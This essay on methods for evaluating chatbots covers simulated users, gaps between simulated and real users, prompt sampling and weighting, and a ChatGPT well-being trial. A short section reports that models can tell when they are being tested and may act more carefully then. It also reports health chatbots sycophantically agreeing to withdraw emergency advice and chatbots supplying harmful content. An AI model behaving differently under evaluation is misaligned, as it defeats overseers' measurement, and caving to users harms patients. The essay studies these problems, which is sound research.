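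The dispute over parental alerts is also partly about test conditions. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's without triggering an alert. The four alerts they did receive all came on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI told Fried that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Fowler answers that the testers also saw failures well after that. Using a new account is a test condition, just as using a scripted prompt is. A teenager who has talked to ChatGPT about self-harm for months might trigger an alert where the testers didn't, but one who opens an account in the middle of a crisis would be in the testers' position. Torney concedes that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life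 alongside the product".

### How a simulated user works

Human testers can take weeks to complete a full assessment, so researchers who need thousands of conversations usually have a language model play the user. They start by writing a goal for the simulated user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer gets a short description of its constraints and its goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.

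Next, researchers add a persona, which describes who is asking. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 personas for *VERA-MH*, which tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Clinicians set the proportions at 30% high risk, 30% medium risk, 30% low risk and 10% no risk. The researchers then assigned age, isolation, access to care and other traits at random, independently of each other. This guarantees variety, but among real people such traits tend to be correlated. The risk proportions are artificial too. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT, well under 1% of its users.

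Once the conversation starts, a program passes messages between the simulating model and the assistant. The simulating model receives the goal, the persona and everything said so far, and writes the user's next message. The assistant receives only the messages. The program adds the assistant's reply to the record and repeats the process. Because each user message depends on the last reply, the simulated user can respond to an unexpected question, which a fixed list of prompts can't do.

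A stopping rule determines when a simulated conversation ends. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) prompted the simulating model after every reply to decide whether to stop. Belli and colleagues recommend a limit of 30 turns, and told their simulated users to leave if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical chatbots, sets a limit of 10 turns and ends the conversation early if the chatbot hands the case to a clinician. A failure that usually appears around the fifteenth turn would show up under the 30-turn limit but not the 10-turn limit.

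Finally, a judge, usually another language model, scores the conversation. The judge in *VERA-MH* answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no. Its ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings about as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other. However, the judge and the clinicians were rating simulated conversations, so their agreement is not evidence that the simulated users behave like people in a crisis.

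Without specific instructions, models that simulate users don't write like real users. Belli's first simulated users wrote several well-formed paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their own state of mind between asterisks. The researchers had to add instructions to stop this. Similar instructions weren't enough to make Bean's simulated patients realistic.

### Simulated customers and human ones

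*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated users differ from people. In 165 τ-bench tasks from an airline and a shop, 451 people in the United States played the customer, a role usually given to a language model. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in its success rate reflect differences between the users.

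The researchers compared behavior on four dimensions. Communication style covers such things as politeness and the length of messages. Information pattern is how much the customer reveals and how early. Clarification includes asking questions and expressing doubt, and error reaction includes frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Each dimension combines several simple measures, mostly counts of words and patterns. If M is the simulator's value on a measure and H is the human value, the score is

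similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 7.

Two further components of the index compare the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent after the conversation, and how often the agent succeeded with each. To compare success, the researchers sorted tasks into five bands of difficulty and averaged the differences in success rate across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. The User-Sim Index is the unweighted average of all six components, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the groups of people with each other in the same way gave a score of 92.7.

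| Component | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Style accounts for more than 40% of the gap. One style measure is how often a message contains a long dash, which probably has little effect on whether an agent can change a flight. The index is therefore a better guide to how human a simulator seems than to how misleading its test results will be.

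As the agent, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer, and did better with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who cooperate, supply the facts early and seldom complain. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the exchange took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to go ahead and add bags to that booking.

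These success rates come from an automatic check of whether the database ends up in the expected state, but people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes. The 14-point difference therefore shows that simulators change a benchmark score, but not that they change how many customers leave satisfied. Four models trained specifically to imitate users had lower success rates than human users did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

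Asking a simulator to act more human didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but its share of messages that sounded uncertain rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The people in this comparison were following a script too. Each played an invented customer with a written task, so none of them stood to lose a flight or a refund. The researchers also used GPT-5 to grade how well each person had played the part, and kept only the conversations that passed. This may have removed participants who wandered off the task, as real customers do. The score of 92.7 therefore measures how closely groups of competent role-players resemble each other. Real customers could differ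 more from the simulators, since people with their own money at stake presumably get angry sooner. They could also be more like the simulators in some ways, because someone who really bought an air purifier can look up the order.

Wang and colleagues compared people and simulators on planning tasks such as organizing a trip or choosing a gift. Their 146 participants also had assigned tasks, but could ask for a different one if theirs didn't fit their lives. Across 2,124 conversations, people tended to work through the problem step by step. In 1,856 simulated conversations, the models more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The comparison is less controlled than Zhou's, because people talked to a mixture of assistants while simulators talked only to GPT models, but it supports the same conclusion. Laban's simulated user, which had to reveal one fact at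 a time, may have differed from people in the opposite direction. Depending on its instructions, a simulated user can make an assistant's task easier or harder than people would.

### Pushback in real conversations

Comparing simulated users with people who had their own reasons for writing requires platform logs. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to study how people respond when an assistant disagrees with them. Huang looked for replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or clearly endorsed a position the user had stated. For each reply, a simulator used the conversation up to that point to write the user's next message. A language model then labeled the real and simulated messages without being told which were which. It counted a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what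 the assistant had said, or insisted on the original position.

The main comparison uses GPT-6 Luna as the simulator and covers 1,777 conversations in which both the real and the simulated user replied. Huang also tried GPT-6.1 Sol on nearly all the conversations and three Claude models on about 200.

| Share of replies with pushback | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
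| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users pushed back about 12 points more often when the assistant had challenged them, and Luna pushed back equally often either way. Huang defines the stance gap, D, as

D = (simulated rate after a challenge − simulated rate after an endorsement) − (real rate after a challenge − real rate after an endorsement)

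D measures whether a simulator reacts to disagreement as people do, so a simulator that pushed back ten points too often in both situations would still have a D of zero. Luna's D is −0.12 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.08). Opus and Sonnet are close to real users on this measure, although they push back roughly twice as often as real users or more.

Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant challenged the user, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if a judge considered the assistant's position correct and 49% if the judge considered it incorrect. When the assistant endorsed the user's view, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if the assistant was judged correct and 58% if it was judged incorrect. Real users' rates were only about five points higher when the assistant was judged incorrect, whether it had challenged or endorsed them. In one conversation, the user argued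 that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, objected that the argument was wrong.

Some tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or give in to users, use a simulated user to press a model to change its answer. If the simulated user objects mostly when the model has made a mistake, a model that gives in will often be correcting itself, and it is hard to tell from the test whether the model is being sycophantic or accurate.

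Luna may have pushed back more often than was counted. After 21% of challenges, it wrote that the assistant had misunderstood the request, and about half of a sample of 40 such messages were insistence in other words. Correcting for this puts D between −0.08 and −0.05. The selection of clear challenges also matters, because in a random sample of 50 challenges only 8% to 10% of real users pushed back. Language models did all the labeling, and the main judge came from the same family as Luna. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, found a gap in the same direction, but a third found almost none.

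Real users also sometimes left the conversation, slightly more often after a challenge, whereas simulators seldom left. In a smaller sample, with leaving counted as no pushback, D widened to −0.17. A test built on Luna would therefore include arguments that real people would have abandoned. Huang's simulators also wrote only one message each, starting from a real conversation, so their errors could not accumulate as they would over thirty turns.

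Showing Luna examples of what real users wrote in similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but left it just as insensitive to disagreement. Huang's other simulators did better with the same prompt, so researchers have good reason to run this kind of check on the model they plan to use. Zhou's index can't replace this check because it compares how often simulators and people do something, not whether the same events lead them to do it.

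### Prompts that look like tests

Scripts can also alter the assistant's behavior by revealing that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. Both Gemini and people spotted tests more easily when the transcript showed a model working as an agent with tools than when it showed ordinary chat.

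Those models are now more than a year old, and simulated users' messages contain many clues that no person wrote them. In Zhou's 50-task comparison, GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59% of its messages, while people used one in 1.7% of theirs. A model that can recognize a test may not behave differently in it. But if it is more careful when it detects one, a scripted study will underestimate failures in ordinary use, and weighting the results by the natural mix of topics won't correct the error. A newer model may also seem safer than its predecessor only because it recognizes the prompts better, which would distort comparisons over time.

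Uncertainty about whether the model detected a test weakens good results more than bad ones. A harmful reply is harmful even if the model detected a test, so the failures that CCDH's prompts produced still count. Safe replies to all 60 prompts would be less reassuring, because the model might answer real users differently. Taking prompts from logs reduces the problem, as does having human testers type their own messages into the real product, though a 13-year-old who raises self-harm within minutes of opening an account may also look like a test.

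### Rare failures and the case for scripts

Researchers could not ethically recruit suicidal teenagers to find out whether a chatbot will give them bad advice. Paying adults to play the teenagers is easier to justify, but Belli and colleagues argue that this is expensive and slow and also raises ethical questions. If researchers wait for failures to appear in logs, real people suffer them first. With invented users, researchers can test a product before its release without exposing anyone to harm.

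Invented users also make rare failures easier to find, just as assigned topics make it easier to find conversations on rare subjects. Suppose ChatGPT mishandled one in a thousand of the conversations in which people express suicidal intent. With 1.2 million such people a week, at least 1,200 of them would get a bad response. But researchers might have to read hundreds of thousands of randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations before finding one.

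In *SIM-UT*, Mittal and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells this kind of testing, used simulated users to test three health chatbots on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. Local staff compared the simulated users with samples of earlier conversations until they found the simulations realistic. The chatbots correctly recognized emergencies at first, but some withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms. One agreed with a pregnant user that her bleeding was "not a problem". Another agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child, who had an ear infection, had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light.

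The researchers instructed the simulated users to play down their symptoms because simulated users are too agreeable by default. Developers therefore can't use these conversations to estimate how often real patients play down symptoms, but they can see what happens when a patient does, add a safeguard, and run the same scenario again.

Fixed requests are also useful for comparing products. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, put the same request to four chatbots. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. In longer conversations, about one in three of their attempts to obtain harmful content succeeded. That share depends on how hard they tried and what they asked for. The differences between products are more reliable evidence because every product was given the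 same request, though the ranking might have been different with another request.

For ordinary tasks, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. That check is not available for suicidal users. However, the judge in *VERA-MH* can also score conversations from a live product, so a company could apply the same questions to its own logs to find out how often the failures occur among its users.

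## Assigned topics and small sets of prompts

Researchers who recruit people rather than simulate them still have to decide what those people will talk about. If they assign topics, the mix of conversations will differ from the mix in ordinary use, however many people they recruit. Using only a few prompts for each topic also makes the results depend heavily on which prompts the researchers happened to write, and adding participants doesn't fix that either.

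### The same people with and without a topic

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,396 people from around the world. They asked each person for six conversations, two each of three types. In unguided conversations, participants could talk about anything. In values-guided conversations, they had to raise "something important to you or that represents your values", and in controversy-guided conversations, something that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. Participants wrote all their own messages. Because the same people held all three types of conversation, differences between the types come from the instructions rather than from who took part.

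The instructions greatly changed what people talked about. The researchers used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, leaving aside about 30% that fitted none of them. Controversy guidance led to more conversations about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict, and values guidance led to more about relationships, job searches and religion. Without guidance, people more often asked about popular culture, recipes and travel. Climate change was the only topic whose frequency didn't differ significantly across the three types of conversation. Even with instructions this loose, at least two opening messages were fragments copied from them, such as "talk to the model about something important".

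The models' rankings also differed by conversation type. Each opening message went to up to four models, and participants rated every reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Refusals may partly explain this, because a reply containing a refusal scored about nine points out of 100 lower than a similar reply without one, and controversial questions presumably draw more refusals. One participant asked whether trans women should compete professionally against other women, got the same noncommittal answer from two versions of Claude, and rated the replies 5 and 6.

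GPT models also ranked significantly lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models on their own prompts, many of them about coding. Kirk and colleagues suggest that topics, participants or incentives could explain this gap. The comparison within PRISM keeps the participants the same, so it is better evidence that topics alone can change how models rank.

*PRISM-X*, a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025 and added a fourth topic, their emotional well-being. Participants talked to four versions of Meta's Llama side by side without knowing which was which. They preferred the two versions that the researchers had trained on PRISM ratings, and this preference didn't vary significantly with the topic, even though the training data didn't cover emotional well-being.

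The two results are compatible. PRISM's models came from many developers, who had trained them to handle controversial questions in different ways. The four models in PRISM-X came from one family and differed partly in the length of their replies. Every extra 100 characters in a first reply raised by 57% the odds that a participant would choose it, and people may well like longer answers on any topic. The topic mix should matter most when researchers compare models with different strengths.

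### What people use assistants for

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) reanalyzed 7,463 of the PRISM conversations, of which 2,876 were unguided, 2,308 values-guided and 2,279 controversy-guided. The researchers therefore steered about 61% of these conversations, so any average over the full set is drawn mostly from steered ones. Religion, elections and the Israel–Palestine conflict together account for 14.5% of PRISM's opening messages.

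The best evidence on natural use comes from the companies that make the assistants. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from personal ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) listed practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses, while images and other media made up 7.8% of messages.

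Emotional conversations are a small part of ChatGPT use. According to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, United Nations University's summary of an earlier OpenAI paper, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to do something, and 11% expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything. The summary puts the share about relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%. Neither the 11% nor the 1.9% exactly measures emotional conversations. For example, a request for advice after a breakup would count as asking, and an enthusiastic remark about football would count as expressing. Still, PRISM-X devoted a quarter of its trials to emotional well-being, about 13 times the 1.9% share.

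Claude's mix of uses is very different from ChatGPT's. Anthropic (2026) sampled a week of Claude use in February, and The Decoder reports that coding was the top application at 35%. In the earlier OpenAI paper, programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Researchers therefore have to choose which product's users to describe.

They also have to choose a period, because usage changes. Over the period the earlier paper covers, information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages and writing fell from 36% to 24%. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work-related messages on consumer accounts declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Users' experience may matter too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first weeks, though this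 count is cumulative, so it can't fall. In June, Anthropic (2026) began sampling often enough to track hourly use, which could help researchers match the mix to the time of day a study ran.

A topic's share of use also depends on whether researchers count messages or conversations. OpenAI samples messages directly for Signals, but for the earlier paper it sampled conversations and took one message from each, so the reported shares differ somewhat. Suppose 3% of conversations are emotional, and these average 20 messages while the rest average 5. Emotional conversations then contain 11% of all messages. A researcher who assigns whole conversations should compare the mix of assigned topics with each topic's share of conversations.

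The Signals data also leave out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product Codex, users who give an age under 18, people who opted out of sharing messages for training, and deleted conversations. If people delete embarrassing conversations more often than other conversations, the published share of emotional conversations is too low.

Letting participants choose the topic isn't enough to reproduce the natural mix. Of the PRISM participants who had used a language model before, 27% had used one for programming and 37% for professional work. Programming was not among the 22 topics identified in the study's conversations, although a topic needed at least 80 similar messages to be counted. Participants were doing a paid study rather than their own work, and the researchers had told the models to keep replies to about 50 words, which is too short for most code.

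### Prompts as a random factor

A researcher who wants to know how often an assistant flatters people in emotional conversations might write ten emotional prompts and have many participants send each one. The researcher would then be drawing a conclusion about emotional conversations in general from only ten ways of starting one.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers who compared how people handle different kinds of words, such as nouns and verbs, tested whether the difference would hold for new people, but not whether it would hold for new words. In 2012, Judd, Westfall and Kenny made the same case for social psychology in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*. They showed that researchers who ignore variation among their stimuli, such as photographs of faces, can get false positives far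 more often than the intended 5%. The remedy is to treat the stimuli as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger set, as researchers already do with participants.

Suppose a study has k prompts and n participants for each prompt, and each participant has one conversation. Let σp be the standard deviation of the behavior rate across all the prompts the researcher could have used, and σe² the variance of single conversations around their own prompt's rate. Then

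variance of the mean = σp²/k + σe²/(kn)

The second term shrinks as more people take part, but the first depends only on the number and variety of prompts. With ten prompts and a σp of 0.2, the first term is 0.04/10, or 0.004, so the standard error (the square root of the variance) can't fall below about 0.063 however many people take part.

The table below assumes an average behavior rate of 40%. A yes-or-no outcome with that rate has a total variance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Of this, 0.04 is variance between prompts, which leaves 0.20 for σe².

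| Prompts | Participants per prompt | Conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.037 |

Recruiting a hundred times as many participants barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 200 participants over 100 prompts nearly halves it. With ten prompts, an estimate of 40% is uncertain by at least 12 percentage points either way. A researcher who treated the 20,000 conversations as independent would report a standard error of about 0.0035, which is 18 times too small.

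Prompts can differ from each other even more than this. For a given model and scenario, Bean's simulated patients usually all succeeded or all failed, so the repeats added almost no information. If each of CCDH's 60 prompts had either always or never produced a harmful reply, σp would be about 0.5 and the standard error about 0.064, as large as with the ten prompts above.

How much a small set of prompts affects a comparison depends on the design. If researchers compare ten emotional prompts with ten practical ones, both sets add error, and the standard error of the difference is at least 0.089. A gap of 15 points could then easily come from the choice of prompts. If they instead send the same ten prompts to two models, a prompt that causes trouble for one will often cause trouble for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. The remaining error depends on how much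 the gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is at least 0.032.

When the outcome is a user's opinion, results also vary a lot from person to person. PRISM happens to include 40 cases in which different people rated the same reply to the same message. The highest and lowest scores in each case were 35 points apart on average. Three people asked whether God exists, received the answer "yes", and gave it scores of 71, 17 and 17. A study of satisfaction therefore needs many people as well as many prompts.

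### Using more prompts

Researchers can get many prompts by letting participants write their own. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found 273 groups of closely similar opening messages, averaging fewer than four messages each, so roughly 87% of the 8,011 opening messages had no close match. Because there are nearly as many prompts as conversations, each new participant reduces both terms of the variance. However, researchers can seldom compare how two models, or two participants, handled the same request.

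When participants do share prompts, researchers can fit a model with a random effect for each prompt, for example

log odds of the behavior = a + b · condition + prompt effect + participant effect

The participant effect matters when each person has several conversations. A model like this gives realistic margins of error, but it doesn't make a ten-prompt study more precise, and it estimates σp poorly when there are few prompts. If the standard deviation across ten prompts is 0.2, the true value could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.37.

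Random effects also don't correct a biased choice of prompts. A researcher who thinks of emotional conversations as crises may write ten prompts about crises, whereas PRISM-X participants could follow the instruction about emotional well-being by sharing a positive experience. Drawing prompts at random from platform logs avoids this bias. Researchers can also sample rare topics more heavily, as long as they record the sampling rates.

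But logs cover one product's users in one period, few outsiders can see private logs, and a message from the middle of a conversation may make little sense on its own.

### Reweighting to the natural mix

To match an assigned study to the natural mix, researchers give each conversation on topic x the weight

w(x) = p_natural(x) / p_assigned(x)

where p_natural(x) is the topic's share of ordinary use and p_assigned(x) is its share of the study. The corrected behavior rate is Σwy / Σw, where y is 1 for a conversation that showed the behavior and 0 for one that didn't. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a third of participants had emotional conversations, which make up 3% of ordinary use. Each emotional conversation then gets a weight of 0.09, and each of the others gets 1.455.

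Unequal weights cost precision, because the heavily weighted conversations dominate the average. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size, n_eff, is roughly the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision. If the example had 900 participants, n_eff would be about 636, which is a tolerable loss.

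The loss is much greater when a topic that is common in real use is rare in the study. For example, a study might have only five programming conversations out of 1,000, while researchers want to match programming's share of use, which is 4.2% for ChatGPT and 35% for Claude.

| Target mix | Weight of each programming conversation | Weight of each other conversation | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.4 | 0.96 | 784 |
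| Claude | 70 | 0.65 | 40 |

Weighted to match ChatGPT's mix of topics, the same 1,000 conversations give as much precision as 784 unweighted ones. Weighted to match Claude's mix, they give only as much as 40, and five conversations would determine 35% of the result. Researchers sometimes cap the largest weights, which recovers some precision but leaves part of the mix uncorrected. Choosing the target mix before recruiting and assigning enough people to its common topics works better.

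The effective sample size also does not account for shared prompts. If all five programming conversations began with the same prompt and σp were 0.2, the choice of that prompt alone would add a standard error of 0.07 to the estimate for Claude's mix.

Weighting also requires the same topic labels for the study and the logs. The "emotional wellbeing" conversations in PRISM-X don't exactly match OpenAI's category of relationships and personal reflection. To calculate the weights properly, a researcher would have to run the same classifier on both sets of conversations.

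Weighting can't correct for a topic that never came up in the study. If p_assigned(x) is zero, the weight is undefined and there are no conversations to apply it to, so the weighted average describes ordinary use without that topic. Researchers can still calculate limits for the overall rate. Suppose a study contains no programming, and the weighted rate for everything else is 3%. With ChatGPT's mix of topics, the overall rate must be between 2.9%, if the behavior never occurs in programming conversations, and 7.1%, if it always does. With Claude's mix, the limits are about 2% and 37%.

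A text-only study has this kind of gap because it can't include messages that involve images and other media, which make up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages. Simulated users can leave gaps too. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile and the same topic instructions. Some groups of topics, including abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and immigration to the UK, came up only in the human participants' conversations. GPT-4o more often raised familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. A researcher who had only the simulated conversations couldn't tell that the other topics were missing, or recover them by weighting.

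## A daily quota of conversation: the 28-day ChatGPT trial and ChatGPT's own logs

Weights can bring a study's topics closer to ordinary use, but they can't show what participants would have done if nobody had asked them to chat every day. That limit applies to the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI and which gave participants the sentence about gratitude. Alongside the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analyzed conversations that ChatGPT users had started themselves. They applied the same automated classifiers to these conversations and the trial's, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons of assigned and natural use of a single product.

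### Nine groups and a five-minute minimum

Fang and colleagues gave each participant a new ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and asked for at least five minutes of conversation a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to one of three topic groups. The personal group received daily prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory", and the non-personal group received prompts such as "Help me learn how to save money and budget effectively". The open-ended group could talk about anything.

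The researchers also assigned each participant a mode of conversation. A third typed, and the rest used Advanced Voice Mode, in which one model processes and produces speech directly. The researchers used the system prompt to make the voice's personality either more engaging than ChatGPT's default (the "engaging" voice) or more distant and professional (the "neutral" voice). Three topics and three modes made nine groups, with an average of 109 people in each by the end.

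The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants could use their accounts as much as they liked, but most spent roughly the five minutes requested. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. The open-ended group averaged 6.02 minutes, and the two groups with supplied topics averaged 4.92 and 5.12. Participants had 31,857 conversations in total, or about 32 each, slightly more than one a day.

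Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socializing with real people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, both from 1 to 5. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported several differences between groups, which Phang and colleagues repeat. One was that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. The October revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of mode or topic on any of the four outcomes.

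The revised result is more reliable. In the March version, a model that used the weekly surveys had already shown no significant effects of mode or topic. Another regression in that version listed 4,896 residual degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left to estimate the error), far more than 981 people with one final score each can supply. If that regression counted each person several times, its margins of error were too small.

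The trial could still have missed a small effect. With about 327 people in each topic group, the difference between two groups is uncertain by about 0.15 standard deviations either way, before any adjustment for starting scores. The trial is therefore good evidence against large average effects but much weaker evidence about effects on a few people. If personal prompts made 5% of participants more dependent by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, which the trial would probably miss.

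By the end of the month, participants as a whole were less lonely and also socialized less. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The time of year could have caused them, or people who felt unusually lonely when they signed up may have returned to their usual state. The null result is also limited, because if daily conversation affected all nine groups equally, comparing them would not reveal the effect.

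### Voice and text in the logs and in the trial

Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the assistant uses a pet name. They first ran the classifiers on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024. Most of the emotional cues were three to ten times as frequent in voice conversations as in text. Someone with only these logs might reasonably conclude that talking aloud to ChatGPT makes people more emotional with it.

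Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that participants assigned to voice had more emotional conversations than those assigned to text. The assistant's own messages contained more emotional cues in the engaging voice than in the neutral one, but the most in text.

| | Platform logs | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose voice or text | The user, each time | The researchers, for 28 days |
| Voice personality | ChatGPT's own | Engaging or neutral |
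| Topic | The user's own | Supplied to two groups in three |
| Emotional cues | Most were 3 to 10 times as frequent in voice | No clear excess in voice; assistant's cues most frequent in text |

Phang and colleagues attribute the difference to self-selection, meaning that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Some invented figures show that this could produce the whole gap. If people want an emotional conversation 5% of the time, and use voice for 40% of those conversations and 8% of all others, then 20.8% of voice conversations are emotional, compared with 3.3% of text conversations. The rate is about six times as high in voice, even though this example assumes that the mode has no effect on anyone.

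Selection can also occur within one person, who might type at the office and talk aloud at home after a bad day. Researchers can't distinguish this from two people with different habits by counting conversations. They could compare each user's voice conversations with the same user's text conversations, which would remove differences between people but not differences between the situations in which a person types or talks.

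The logs contain another hint of selection. ChatGPT's older Standard Voice Mode transcribed the user's speech, sent the text to an ordinary model and read the reply aloud. Conversations in this mode contained slightly more emotional cues on average than those in the newer, more lifelike Advanced Voice Mode. A more expressive voice is therefore unlikely to explain why voice conversations were so much more emotional than text conversations, though Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have got used to the new mode.

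The trial changed more than who picked the mode, so the reversal could have other explanations. An obvious one is that the researchers altered the assistant's personality. The neutral voice had instructions to be distant, so it was bound to show less affection than ChatGPT's usual voice. But the engaging voice also fell below text, which is hard to explain this way because the researchers had made it more engaging than the default. The altered personalities also explain little about the participants' own messages, where voice had no clear lead either.

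Privacy may matter more, since most people will talk aloud about a divorce only where nobody can overhear them. On the platform, a user with no privacy can type or wait. Participants assigned to voice had to talk for five minutes every day, and some presumably did so with other people nearby. Voice mode was also unfamiliar to many, as about 70% of participants had never used it before. The lack of privacy and the unfamiliarity would both make assigned voice conversations less personal than chosen ones, even for people who like talking to ChatGPT.

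The supplied topics could also have hidden an effect of voice, because a request to reflect on a treasured memory invites a warm reply in any mode. The open-ended group is the fairest place to look for an effect. In that group, participants with the engaging voice were significantly more likely than others to use ChatGPT for casual conversation and small talk. This is some evidence that voice changes what people talk about when they choose the topic, although it rests on roughly a ninth of the sample.

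Participants assigned to a voice could still type, because the researchers could not turn text off. Any typed conversations in the voice groups would make voice and text look more alike.

The last explanation is the way the classifiers counted. In the trial, a classifier marked a whole conversation as containing a cue if any single message did. If each message has a chance q of being marked, then for a conversation of m messages

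chance of marking the conversation = 1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 1%, this is 4.9% for five messages and 18.2% for twenty. A difference in length between voice and text conversations could therefore create or hide a gap between them. Phang and colleagues note this bias toward long conversations and ran an analysis that adjusts for it. For their main platform data, they ran the model on each whole conversation instead of message by message. This makes it risky to compare levels of emotional cues between the platform and the trial, but it matters less for comparing voice with text within either one.

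Self-selection is still the most likely reason for most of the gap in the logs, because privacy, personalities and counting rules are unlikely to have cancelled out a real three- to tenfold effect. But the trial doesn't give a clean estimate of how much voice itself contributes. To get one, researchers would need to assign people to ChatGPT's ordinary voice or text mode, let them choose their own topics, and count cues the same way in both groups.

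### What the quota changed

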